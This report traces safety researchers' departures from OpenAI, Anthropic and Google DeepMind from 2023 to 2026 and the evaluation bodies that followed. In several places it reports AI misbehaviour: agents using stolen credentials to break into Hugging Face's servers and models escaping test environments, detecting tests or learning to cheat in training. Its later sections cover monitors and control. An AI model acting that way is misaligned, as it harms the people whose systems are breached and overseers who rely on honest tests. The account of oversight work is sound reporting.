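All six of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received close to 20 per cent. It had a much smaller allocation in the company's normal budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra capacity for new projects, but managers routinely turned down this team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, usually told the team, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and others took part in the decisions. In December 2023 the team published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves, but the team had to give up more ambitious ideas for lack of chips.

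OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, so there is no detailed account from its side. The company could argue that only ten of the 48 months had passed when the team ended. It could also argue that its announcement said it expected other teams to contribute to the same problem, so some of their compute might count toward the promise. Neither point explains why managers kept refusing requests from a team that was so far below its share.

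It is also unclear how OpenAI used the chips instead. Taking compute from a safety team to serve ChatGPT's users would clearly be a turn toward products. Using it to train the next model would favor one kind of research over another, though OpenAI soon turns its new models into products.

### The resignations of Sutskever and Leike

The team also lost its protector, Sutskever. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and had the job of telling Altman. The staff rebelled, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever and several other members involved left the board. Sutskever never returned to work, although he did not formally leave OpenAI until May 2024.

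Kahn's sources said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about compute. Five thought the shortage got worse after November, while one said it had been there from the start. Both may be right, since a team can be short of chips under a powerful leader and even shorter without one. In Klepper and Thompson's model, people who lose influence may leave even if nobody's opinion has changed, and the safety researchers at OpenAI had just lost much of theirs. They also learned that the board, which the 2019 structure had put above the investors, could not remove a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep.

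Sutskever and Leike gave very different statements when they announced their resignations within days of each other in May 2024, though many people have treated their departures as a joint protest. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point. He said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Sutskever was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial".

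Of the people discussed so far, Leike most clearly fits the common story of researchers leaving over products. He named products as the problem on the day he explained his resignation, when he had no new company to promote, and five other people supported what he said about compute. Sutskever's reasons remain uncertain. The only reason he gave at the time was not about products, so it does not support counting him as someone who left over them. He may have meant what he wrote. He may also have wanted to avoid another public fight after November, or had little choice about leaving after trying to dismiss Altman, who was back in charge.

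OpenAI then disbanded the Superalignment team and moved its members, about 25 people, to other parts of the company. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model". They wanted to put more effort into testing models under development and less into theories about how to control much more powerful ones. They were defending the company, but they also disagreed with the team about research. Many engineers think that people learn to make a technology safe by working with it. The team had started from the view that such lessons might no longer apply once the systems were smarter than the people testing them.

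### Exit agreements that threatened vested shares

The agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign make Sutskever's kind words, and the silence of many others, harder to interpret. As Kahn describes them, these agreements barred former employees from criticising the company, and even from acknowledging that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the ban, could lose their vested shares.

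Employees who leave a company normally forfeit only their unvested shares. California law let OpenAI's staff go to work for a competitor, but under their exit agreements they could lose vested shares worth a fortune if they explained why they had left.

After the news site Vox reported the terms in May 2024, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that it was already changing the paperwork, and that worried former employees could contact him. But a threat can keep people quiet even if no one carries it out, just as non-competes discourage some workers from leaving in states where courts will not enforce them.

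The agreements also make the evidence about compute harder to assess. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous for fear of losing their jobs, their vested shares or both, so outsiders cannot check who they were or what they had seen. Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo still criticised OpenAI openly. Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had resigned in April and refused to sign, expecting to lose his shares. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". People who speak despite that risk are probably sincere, but they are also likely to be the angriest, and those who left with milder doubts had good reason to say nothing.

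### How many safety researchers left in 2024

The best-known figure for the departures also comes from Kokotajlo. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate, given in August 2024, that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of AGI and about 16 were left. He described this loss of about 14 people, nearly half, as a slow and steady exodus over the year. The article names eight of those who had gone, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo and his former colleague William Saunders bring the count to 12, so a total of about 14 is believable.

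Kokotajlo's estimate is limited because he had left the company four months earlier, gave round numbers and decided for himself who counted. The 30 were people concerned with future, very powerful systems, and did not include staff who worked on the safety of existing products. Some members of the Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could do similar work, and it is not clear how he counted them. The figure also leaves out anyone OpenAI might hire later.

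Any group of 30 people at an AI company will lose some members in a year. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that 67 per cent of the people OpenAI hired were still there two years later, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind and 80 per cent at Anthropic. If people leave at a steady rate, OpenAI loses about 18 per cent of them each year, or one in eight over eight months. A group of 30 would have lost about four people between January and August 2024. Even at twice that rate, it would have lost only seven.

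The comparison is rough. SignalFire's figure covers recent hires in all jobs, and long-serving researchers with offers from competitors may be more likely to leave. 2024 was also an unusual year at OpenAI, where several leaders with no particular connection to safety resigned, including Murati in September. In a small group, one resignation also makes others more likely, as at AT&T Labs, where Peter Shor left because so many of his colleagues had gone. Still, 14 departures are too many to attribute to ordinary turnover, and the safety researchers almost certainly left faster than other staff.

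Kokotajlo did not claim to know all their reasons. He thought they had left without coordinating, with "people sort of individually giving up". He suspected that many shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready to deal with it. He also described a chilling effect on research about the risks, because the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what the company would publish. His doubts had begun before the board dismissed Altman, but the removal of three board members who focused on safety "sort of sealed the deal".

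At least one person on Goldman's list gave a different explanation. Schulman moved to Anthropic that August, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that he was not leaving for lack of support, since OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in alignment research. Leike had said nearly the opposite three months earlier. Schulman had helped to found OpenAI, however, and may have wanted to leave on good terms.

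An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and welcomed rigorous debate about the risks. OpenAI had by then set up a safety and security committee and appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board. These steps put more people in charge of overseeing safety but did not replace the researchers who had been working on how to control future systems.

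Some leading researchers, including Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought the threat of AGI to humanity was overhyped. They believed that AGI was decades away and that AI could help with existing dangers such as climate change and pandemics. They also worried that fear of AGI would produce laws that punished the developers of models instead of regulating how people used them. They cited SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful models. OpenAI also opposed the bill, and Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to its sponsor that the company's complaints did not seem to be in good faith.

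If Ng, Li and LeCun were right, managers who gave the Superalignment team's chips to someone else were using a scarce resource sensibly. AI has since advanced so quickly that "decades away" is much harder to defend, but the size of the danger is still disputed. Even if Leike and Kokotajlo were wrong about the risk, they could still have left because they were worried about it.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on how ready the company and the world were for AGI, resigned in October 2024. He wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading laboratory, nor the world was ready, but he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He left mainly because he wanted independence. OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed what its staff wrote, that he found it hard to publish on the subjects he cared about. He thought it reasonable for a company to have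 some restrictions and had helped to write OpenAI's, but those had become too much for him. OpenAI moved the members of his team to other departments. Brundage had more in common with the scientists who left AT&T Labs when it restricted their publications than with Leike, who had lost an argument about what the company should do.

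## 2025 to 2026: Resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a change in what leavers object to

Eleven months after Brundage left OpenAI, Tom Cunningham resigned from its economic research team for a similar reason. In a parting message in September 2025, he told colleagues that the team was struggling to do rigorous analysis while also serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. A year later Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a different complaint. He thought the research itself, at both Anthropic and OpenAI, was moving fast enough to endanger everyone, and he wanted it to slow down. He did not say that Anthropic was neglecting research or hiding its results.

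### Publication, advertising and safety teams at OpenAI

Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had pulled back from publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from the team. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded in a memo that OpenAI had to act as a responsible leader. According to Briefly's summary of the article, the company also said that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. Neither response fully addresses the complaint, because new economists can face the same limits on what they publish, and a company that feels responsible for the effects of its findings has a reason to hold back the alarming ones. Cunningham's complaint was about research freedom, not about whether OpenAI's models were dangerous.

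Zoë Hitzig, another economist, resigned in February 2026, the week OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for the New York Times, she wrote that she feared OpenAI would loosen its advertising rules once it depended on the income, as she thought Facebook had done. Under those rules, advertisers could not influence ChatGPT's answers or see users' conversations, and she expected the first advertisements to comply. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, since AI is expensive to run. Of the complaints in these two years, hers was the most directly about a product.

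That month OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team after 16 months (The Next Web, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*). The Next Web calls the team Superalignment's successor, though OpenAI set it up about five months after Superalignment ended. Mission Alignment's leader, Joshua Achiam, stayed at the company as "chief futurist", so the closure doesn't count as a resignation in protest.

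In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under the same leader as its research teams. Mia Glaese became vice president of research and safety, a new post, and Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left the company. The timing suggests that his departure was connected to the merger, but it does not show that he objected to it. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work would now have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics replied that a safety team is less able to delay a product if it reports to the people who are building it.

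One later event counts in Chen's favour. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of September OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. So the merged organisation could still stop a launch, at least when a test gave a clear result.

### Mrinank Sharma and Alex Turner

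Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. He wrote in his resignation letter that the "world is in peril" from several crises, including AI, and that he had seen constant pressure "to set aside what matters most" in himself, inside Anthropic and in society at large. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes these two phrases, the best known in the letter. Many people read the letter as an accusation against Anthropic, although Sharma did not name a product, a manager or a decision.

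Anthropic weakened its safety policy at about the same time, but Sharma did not connect his resignation to that change. His letter is evidence that a safety researcher found it hard to act on his values at Anthropic, but it does not establish that the company had turned toward products.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had a much more specific objection. Turner resigned after Google signed a contract that let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful government purpose, without restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance. Turner had first tried and failed to get safeguards into the contract, according to OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). Turner objected to how a customer might use a product, which did not depend on any belief about superhuman AI. A defender of the contract could reply that an elected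 government, not its supplier, should decide which lawful uses are acceptable.

In an essay for the AI publication Transformer, Turner was almost as critical of colleagues who had stayed. Some had signed pledges not to support autonomous weapons, and Turner argued that they made those pledges worthless by staying while their company sold AI to the military without limits. If Turner is right, employees' objections carry weight only when they might credibly leave, because managers can ignore someone who never will. However, those who stayed may still influence the next contract, which Turner can no longer do.

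### Jacob Coxon and the objection to the race

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had new reasons to worry in the summer of 2026. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the two companies announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. In OpenAI's case, a group of AI agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for a task. That July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

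Coxon resigned on 8 September. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. His job was to make the models more capable, so he was not a safety researcher by this report's definition.

In seven posts on X, Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Self-improvement means that an AI system does the research needed to build a better one, which then does the next round of research faster. Coxon said that people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed nobody else would act responsibly, and so felt they had to get there first. In *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post that quotes much of the thread, paddo (2026) points out that this is Anthropic's founding argument and that Coxon was leaving because of it. Coxon thought the remedy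 might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected it to come under pressure to "cut corners" later, because the race was getting faster and models were becoming harder to monitor. For example, he said that models could often detect when researchers were testing them. He also thought that people at Anthropic sometimes feared OpenAI and China too much, and that this fear helped to justify pressing ahead.

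Critics pointed out that Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic but only a short time at Anthropic. He told Mills it was four months, while others say he joined in July, which would make it about two months. Either way, he had little time to learn how Anthropic made its decisions. But he resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes his sincerity easier to believe. He kept his shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI as well. Sceptics also noticed that, 18 minutes before his first post, the Wall Street Journal published an article quoting him. This shows that he had planned the announcement, but planning it is not a reason to doubt what he said.

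When Leike left OpenAI, its leaders defended their approach, but Anthropic's staff mostly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan that was "clearly on track". Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, also backed Coxon's account. Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution".

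These replies are good evidence that many people at Anthropic shared Coxon's fear, but much weaker evidence that the fear is justified, since Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) notes that critics accuse both companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. That motive would fit a company's official statements better than it fits Coxon, who had just given up his shares. It would not fit Hubinger well either, because investors do not usually pay more for a company that has no clear plan to control its product.

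More than 100 million people saw Coxon's posts within days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, warns against treating the larger audience as a sign that Coxon was more credible. People often share a claim because others are already sharing it, and the public had become much more hostile to AI companies' data centres since 2024.

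### Joe Benton's case against the race

Joe Benton, who is sometimes listed among the Anthropic employees who supported Coxon, had already left the company's safety team about two weeks earlier. In September Benton published a longer and more careful version of the argument, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026).

Benton mainly argues that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, because each would lose too much by falling behind. Many safety researchers feel trapped as a result. If their company stops, less careful people may take its place, and if it continues, they may be helping to cause enormous harm. Benton insists that no particular company is at fault. Anthropic's incidents had been less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but Benton attributes that partly to luck.

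A second complaint was about secrecy. AI companies usually have stronger models than the ones they sell, and Benton thought a company could lose control of one of these stronger models without the public finding out. So Benton wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving, report accidents and near misses, and let independent evaluators check their safety work. Benton was about to join METR, one of these evaluators.

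Benton asked for less than Coxon did. Benton thought that holding progress at its current speed, instead of letting it accelerate, "could be a win", and was optimistic that engineers could build the tools to do this. But companies that agreed to slow down might break antitrust law, so they would need the government's protection. Unlike Leike in 2024, Benton did not complain that the company had given its safety team too little compute or had put products ahead of it.

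Unlike the engineer in Klepper and Thompson's model, someone who objects to the race can't easily act on that objection by founding a competitor. Coxon and Benton wanted all the companies to move more slowly, and another company would probably speed them up.

### Three dismissals and David Robinson's resignation

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager. The dispute is about how the three handled sensitive information, but it also concerns OpenAI's work with outside evaluators and its ability to monitor its models.

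OpenAI said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not describe the misconduct publicly.

The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Wang said the company objected to her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied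 leaking to the press and said they feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. An employer may have legal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, and people who have just lost their jobs tend to defend their conduct. Both accounts could be partly true, because a manager can enforce a real rule more strictly against someone who has become inconvenient. But the letter's warning that staff had become afraid to speak up does not depend on which account is right. If OpenAI's remaining employees don't know what the three did wrong, they can't easily tell what is safe to say to an outside evaluator.

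David Robinson, who had led the safety team's work on transparency, resigned at about the same time and explained why in The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but that this no longer worked now that its systems were so powerful. Engineers at nuclear power plants plan slowly and add several layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Robinson thought AI companies did not know how to work like this and should learn from people who did. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, and did not accuse them of bad faith. OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

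The change in what leavers objected to was partial and had precedents. Robinson still complained partly about products, blaming a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural network research, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Brundage's 2024 warning had covered every laboratory, not only OpenAI.

The shift probably has two main causes. In 2024 safety researchers were arguing about how to prepare for systems that did not exist yet, so they complained that they lacked the compute and freedom to do that work. By the summer of 2026 AI agents were breaking into other companies' computers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were openly trying to automate AI research. More compute for a safety team no longer seemed enough to people who thought there was too little time to use it. The second cause is that more of the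 well-known leavers came from Anthropic. People who join Anthropic have usually heard the argument that a careful company should stay in the race, so those who leave over safety have probably stopped believing it. But only a handful of people publicly explained why they left, and the next few resignations could show a different pattern.

### How Anthropic became a large public company

In early 2025, investors were about to value Anthropic at more than $60 billion as it hurried to release its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, according to a magazine article carried by Readwise. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 but that it lost $42 billion that year.

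Safety research seems to have helped Anthropic's sales. Fortune (2026) reported in January that many of the methods the company used to prevent catastrophic behaviour also made its models more reliable and easier to control, which business customers wanted. The same work could therefore serve both research and products, although the two are commonly assumed to compete for time.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a share offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is about 650 times the $124 million it raised in its first round. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed just over $97 on the first day, which would value the company at about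 $1.75 trillion. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Anthropic weakened one of its main promises as it grew. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, it committed to testing each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would stop until it had stronger safeguards. The third version of the policy, from early 2026, dropped the commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it could not show that the risk was low enough. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described this as removing a core safety commitment.

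Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, included this change in a list of nine criticisms he published in October. Others included deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft law Anthropic had shared with Congress that would have overridden parts of the states' AI laws. In a long reply, Amodei described the compute deals and research spending as ordinary business, defended the new safety policy as more flexible, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft law and two of its public statements better. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out both sides.

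He also listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money. The company had supported a Californian AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, blocked many biology questions, delayed a powerful model, refused to sell to companies based in China and quarrelled with the Pentagon over military uses. Mowshowitz thinks, however, that circumstances forced Anthropic to take several of these measures.

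### Did Anthropic repeat OpenAI's course?

Anthropic went further commercially than OpenAI had when its founders left OpenAI, and OpenAI was wrong to predict that they would focus less on products. But they do not seem to have left because they opposed products, so Anthropic's commercial growth was less of a reversal than OpenAI's own turn to products in 2020.

The two companies' safety promises are a closer parallel. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its compute and never delivered it. Anthropic promised to stop if it could not make a model safe enough, and withdrew the promise as competitors were catching up or overtaking it. Each company made its promise before it knew what it would have to give up to keep it. Anthropic at least published its new policy, so outsiders could compare the two versions, whereas OpenAI's researchers had to tell a reporter anonymously that they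 had not received their chips. A critic could fairly answer that a promise to stop is little use if a company can withdraw it when stopping puts it at a disadvantage.

Relations between leaders and safety staff look different at the two companies so far. Amodei and Kokotajlo both said they had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders. Coxon and Benton did not accuse Anthropic's leaders of dishonesty in this way, though Coxon said that executives at AI companies express more fear in private than to the press. This may be partly because Anthropic's leaders agree with their critics about the danger. People with harsher complaints may also not have spoken.

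Amodei gives several reasons for staying at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that if careful people refuse to build powerful AI, the world either loses its benefits, including cures for diseases, or leaves the technology to authoritarian governments. He also repeats his "race to the top" argument. In his reply to Calvin, he adds that a company sets an example far more effectively if it is one of the leaders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they are willing to hold one back.

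Amodei and Coxon can agree about the danger and still disagree about what a careful company should do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies are racing and everyone puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent, or 4 per cent if all three slowed down together. Managers at the most careful company think that if it stopped alone, the others would continue at the same speed with worse safeguards, raising the chance to 11 per cent. One of its researchers thinks that competition from the company makes the other two hurry, so stopping would lower the chance to 8 per cent. The managers stay in the race and the researcher resigns, although both would prefer a joint slowdown.

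Nobody can measure what would happen if Anthropic stopped, so the evidence is indirect. In September Sam Altman backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, which suggests that the leading companies sometimes follow one another. But in early November METR found that Anthropic was improving its systems about twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Whatever they intended, Anthropic's founders also gave OpenAI a strong competitor, so the race that Coxon objected to is partly a result of the earlier spin-out.

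Amodei also has a large financial interest in believing that Anthropic should continue. That is a reason to look at what the company gives up, though it does not make his argument wrong. At the end of November he announced that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making future models more capable. The company would also delay the start of pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

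Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes that it might take six more generations of models to reach dangerous abilities, in which case the waits would add up to 12 weeks. Even that overstates the delay, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Under the law that Amodei proposes, the six waits would total about 12 to 18 months. Amodei described the shorter wait as an experiment and a first small step, and a longer one would hold back only Anthropic until its competitors had to do the same.

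## What departing safety researchers founded or joined

Safety researchers who left frontier AI companies but wanted to keep working on safety have mostly gone to rivals that train their own models, groups that test other companies' models, or non-profits that do research or forecasting. A frontier company gives its researchers compute, access to unreleased models, and a salary funded by customers and investors, all of which are hard to find elsewhere.

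The easiest way to keep them is to join an established rival. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in May 2024, and Schulman did the same that August. This suits someone who thinks one company is careless and another is careful, but not someone like Coxon, who objects to the whole AI race, or Brundage, who wanted independence.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever took the most expensive route by founding a new laboratory, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. His co-founders were Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple. The company said it would work only on a safe form of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It promised to pursue that goal without releasing other products first and without short-term commercial pressure, according to 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*.

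OpenAI had made a similar promise in 2019 and launched a product the next year. SSI has kept its promise for longer. By July 2026 it had released no notable model or research paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). It also had no revenue, but investors still funded it. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) lists a first round of $1 billion in September 2024, at a $5 billion valuation, and a reported $2 billion in March 2025. By July 2026 the data firm PitchBook put the total raised at about $7 billion and the company's valuation at $32 billion.

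SSI had mostly used Google's chips before Nvidia announced on 27 July that it was buying a substantial stake. SSI said the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months, as Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. Several newspapers put the investment at $5 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) points out that SSI will probably spend much of that on Nvidia's chips. SSI has no customers to please, but its main supplier now owns part of it, as at Thinking Machines.

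Sutskever's reasons for starting SSI were partly technical. He thinks developers are gaining less and less from making language models bigger, because the models do very well at particular tasks but fail when the setting changes. He wants a method of learning closer to the brain's. LeCun started his company for a similar technical reason, but not out of concern about safety.

Globes reported in late August 2026 that SSI had more than 50 employees in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, and that some of its backers were pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. One of them, the fund manager Gavin Baker, said that SSI would launch its first language model within days, but no launch seems to have followed. Globes also reported speculation that the model can keep learning after training, which today's models mostly cannot do. If that is true, evaluators would have a harder job, because the model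 would keep changing after they tested it.

SSI's promise has been easy to keep so far because investors have continued to fund the company. It will be harder to keep if they stop before the research is finished. Gross, the first chief executive, has left for Meta, and Sutskever has replaced him. SSI's secrecy protects it from competitors but also prevents outsiders from judging whether its work is any safer than OpenAI's. Nvidia got a rare look at the research before investing, but its managers were deciding whether to buy shares and sell chips, not whether the work was safer.

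### METR and AVERI

An organisation that tests other companies' models needs far less money than SSI because it does not have to train any, but it needs the companies' permission.

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, began in 2022 as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI safety researcher, led the team and turned it into an independent non-profit at the end of 2023. METR is best known for measuring a model's "time horizon". Its researchers give the model software tasks and record how long skilled people need for each one. If the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people two hours, its time horizon is two hours. A model with a longer time horizon could do more useful work and more damage without supervision.

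METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. Auditors may go easy on a client to keep a fee, and METR avoids that problem, but it could still go easy on a company to keep its access.

The same page lists 15 evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of which METR carried out in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. METR could also test a released model from OpenAI or Anthropic as an ordinary customer, but it could not test the model before launch or switch off the safeguards to see what the model can do without them.

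METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of what a partnership provides. OpenAI supplied the finished model, a version without the usual restrictions, and the model's raw chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem (METR, 2026). Developers often hide this text from customers, but evaluators can search it for signs that a model is planning to cheat. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR disclosed this at the top of the page, so readers know that OpenAI could have changed the report, but they don't know whether it did.

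METR has also tried assessing whole companies instead of single models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company shared its most capable internal models and answered questions about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which confidential facts it could disclose, and then wrote a public report. This process partly addresses Benton's complaint about secrecy, but the companies choose whether to take part.

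Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026, a little over a year after leaving OpenAI. AVERI works out what an audit of an AI company should cover and tries to persuade insurers, investors, customers and governments to insist on one, but it does not conduct audits itself. Large companies let accountants examine their books because the law and their shareholders require it, whereas an AI company loses very little by refusing an outside safety audit. Fortune reported at the launch that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, which would pay for a small policy institute for a couple of years but not for much work on large models.

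### OpenAI's embedded assessors

By the time Benton left Anthropic, many evaluators thought testing a model from outside was no longer enough. OpenAI had been giving outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, but a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently when a company's own engineers use it for weeks. To find out whether it does, an evaluator needs to see the company's records and talk to its staff.

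After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic said it would bring independent evaluators inside the company, and on 12 September 2026 Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Nine days later the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to raise an alarm. It recommends that the assessments cover at least how a company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models do what people intend.

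OpenAI set out its own principles the next day. One was that assessors should give a company time to fix problems before publishing their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers usually do this with software flaws because publishing a flaw early helps attackers, but the delay is harder to justify for findings about how managers behave.

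On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Only METR comes from the departures described here, but the terms for all four show what an outside evaluator can currently get:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to escape human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
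| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks from early December, one public report |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. It can accidentally teach a model to cheat if cheating scores well. METR can examine copies of the model saved at different points during this training, along with records of what the model did and what OpenAI's monitors caught. This could reveal misbehaviour that the monitors missed, which tests of the finished model could not do.

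Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the conditions. Transluce, a non-profit, accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. It sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about it. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.

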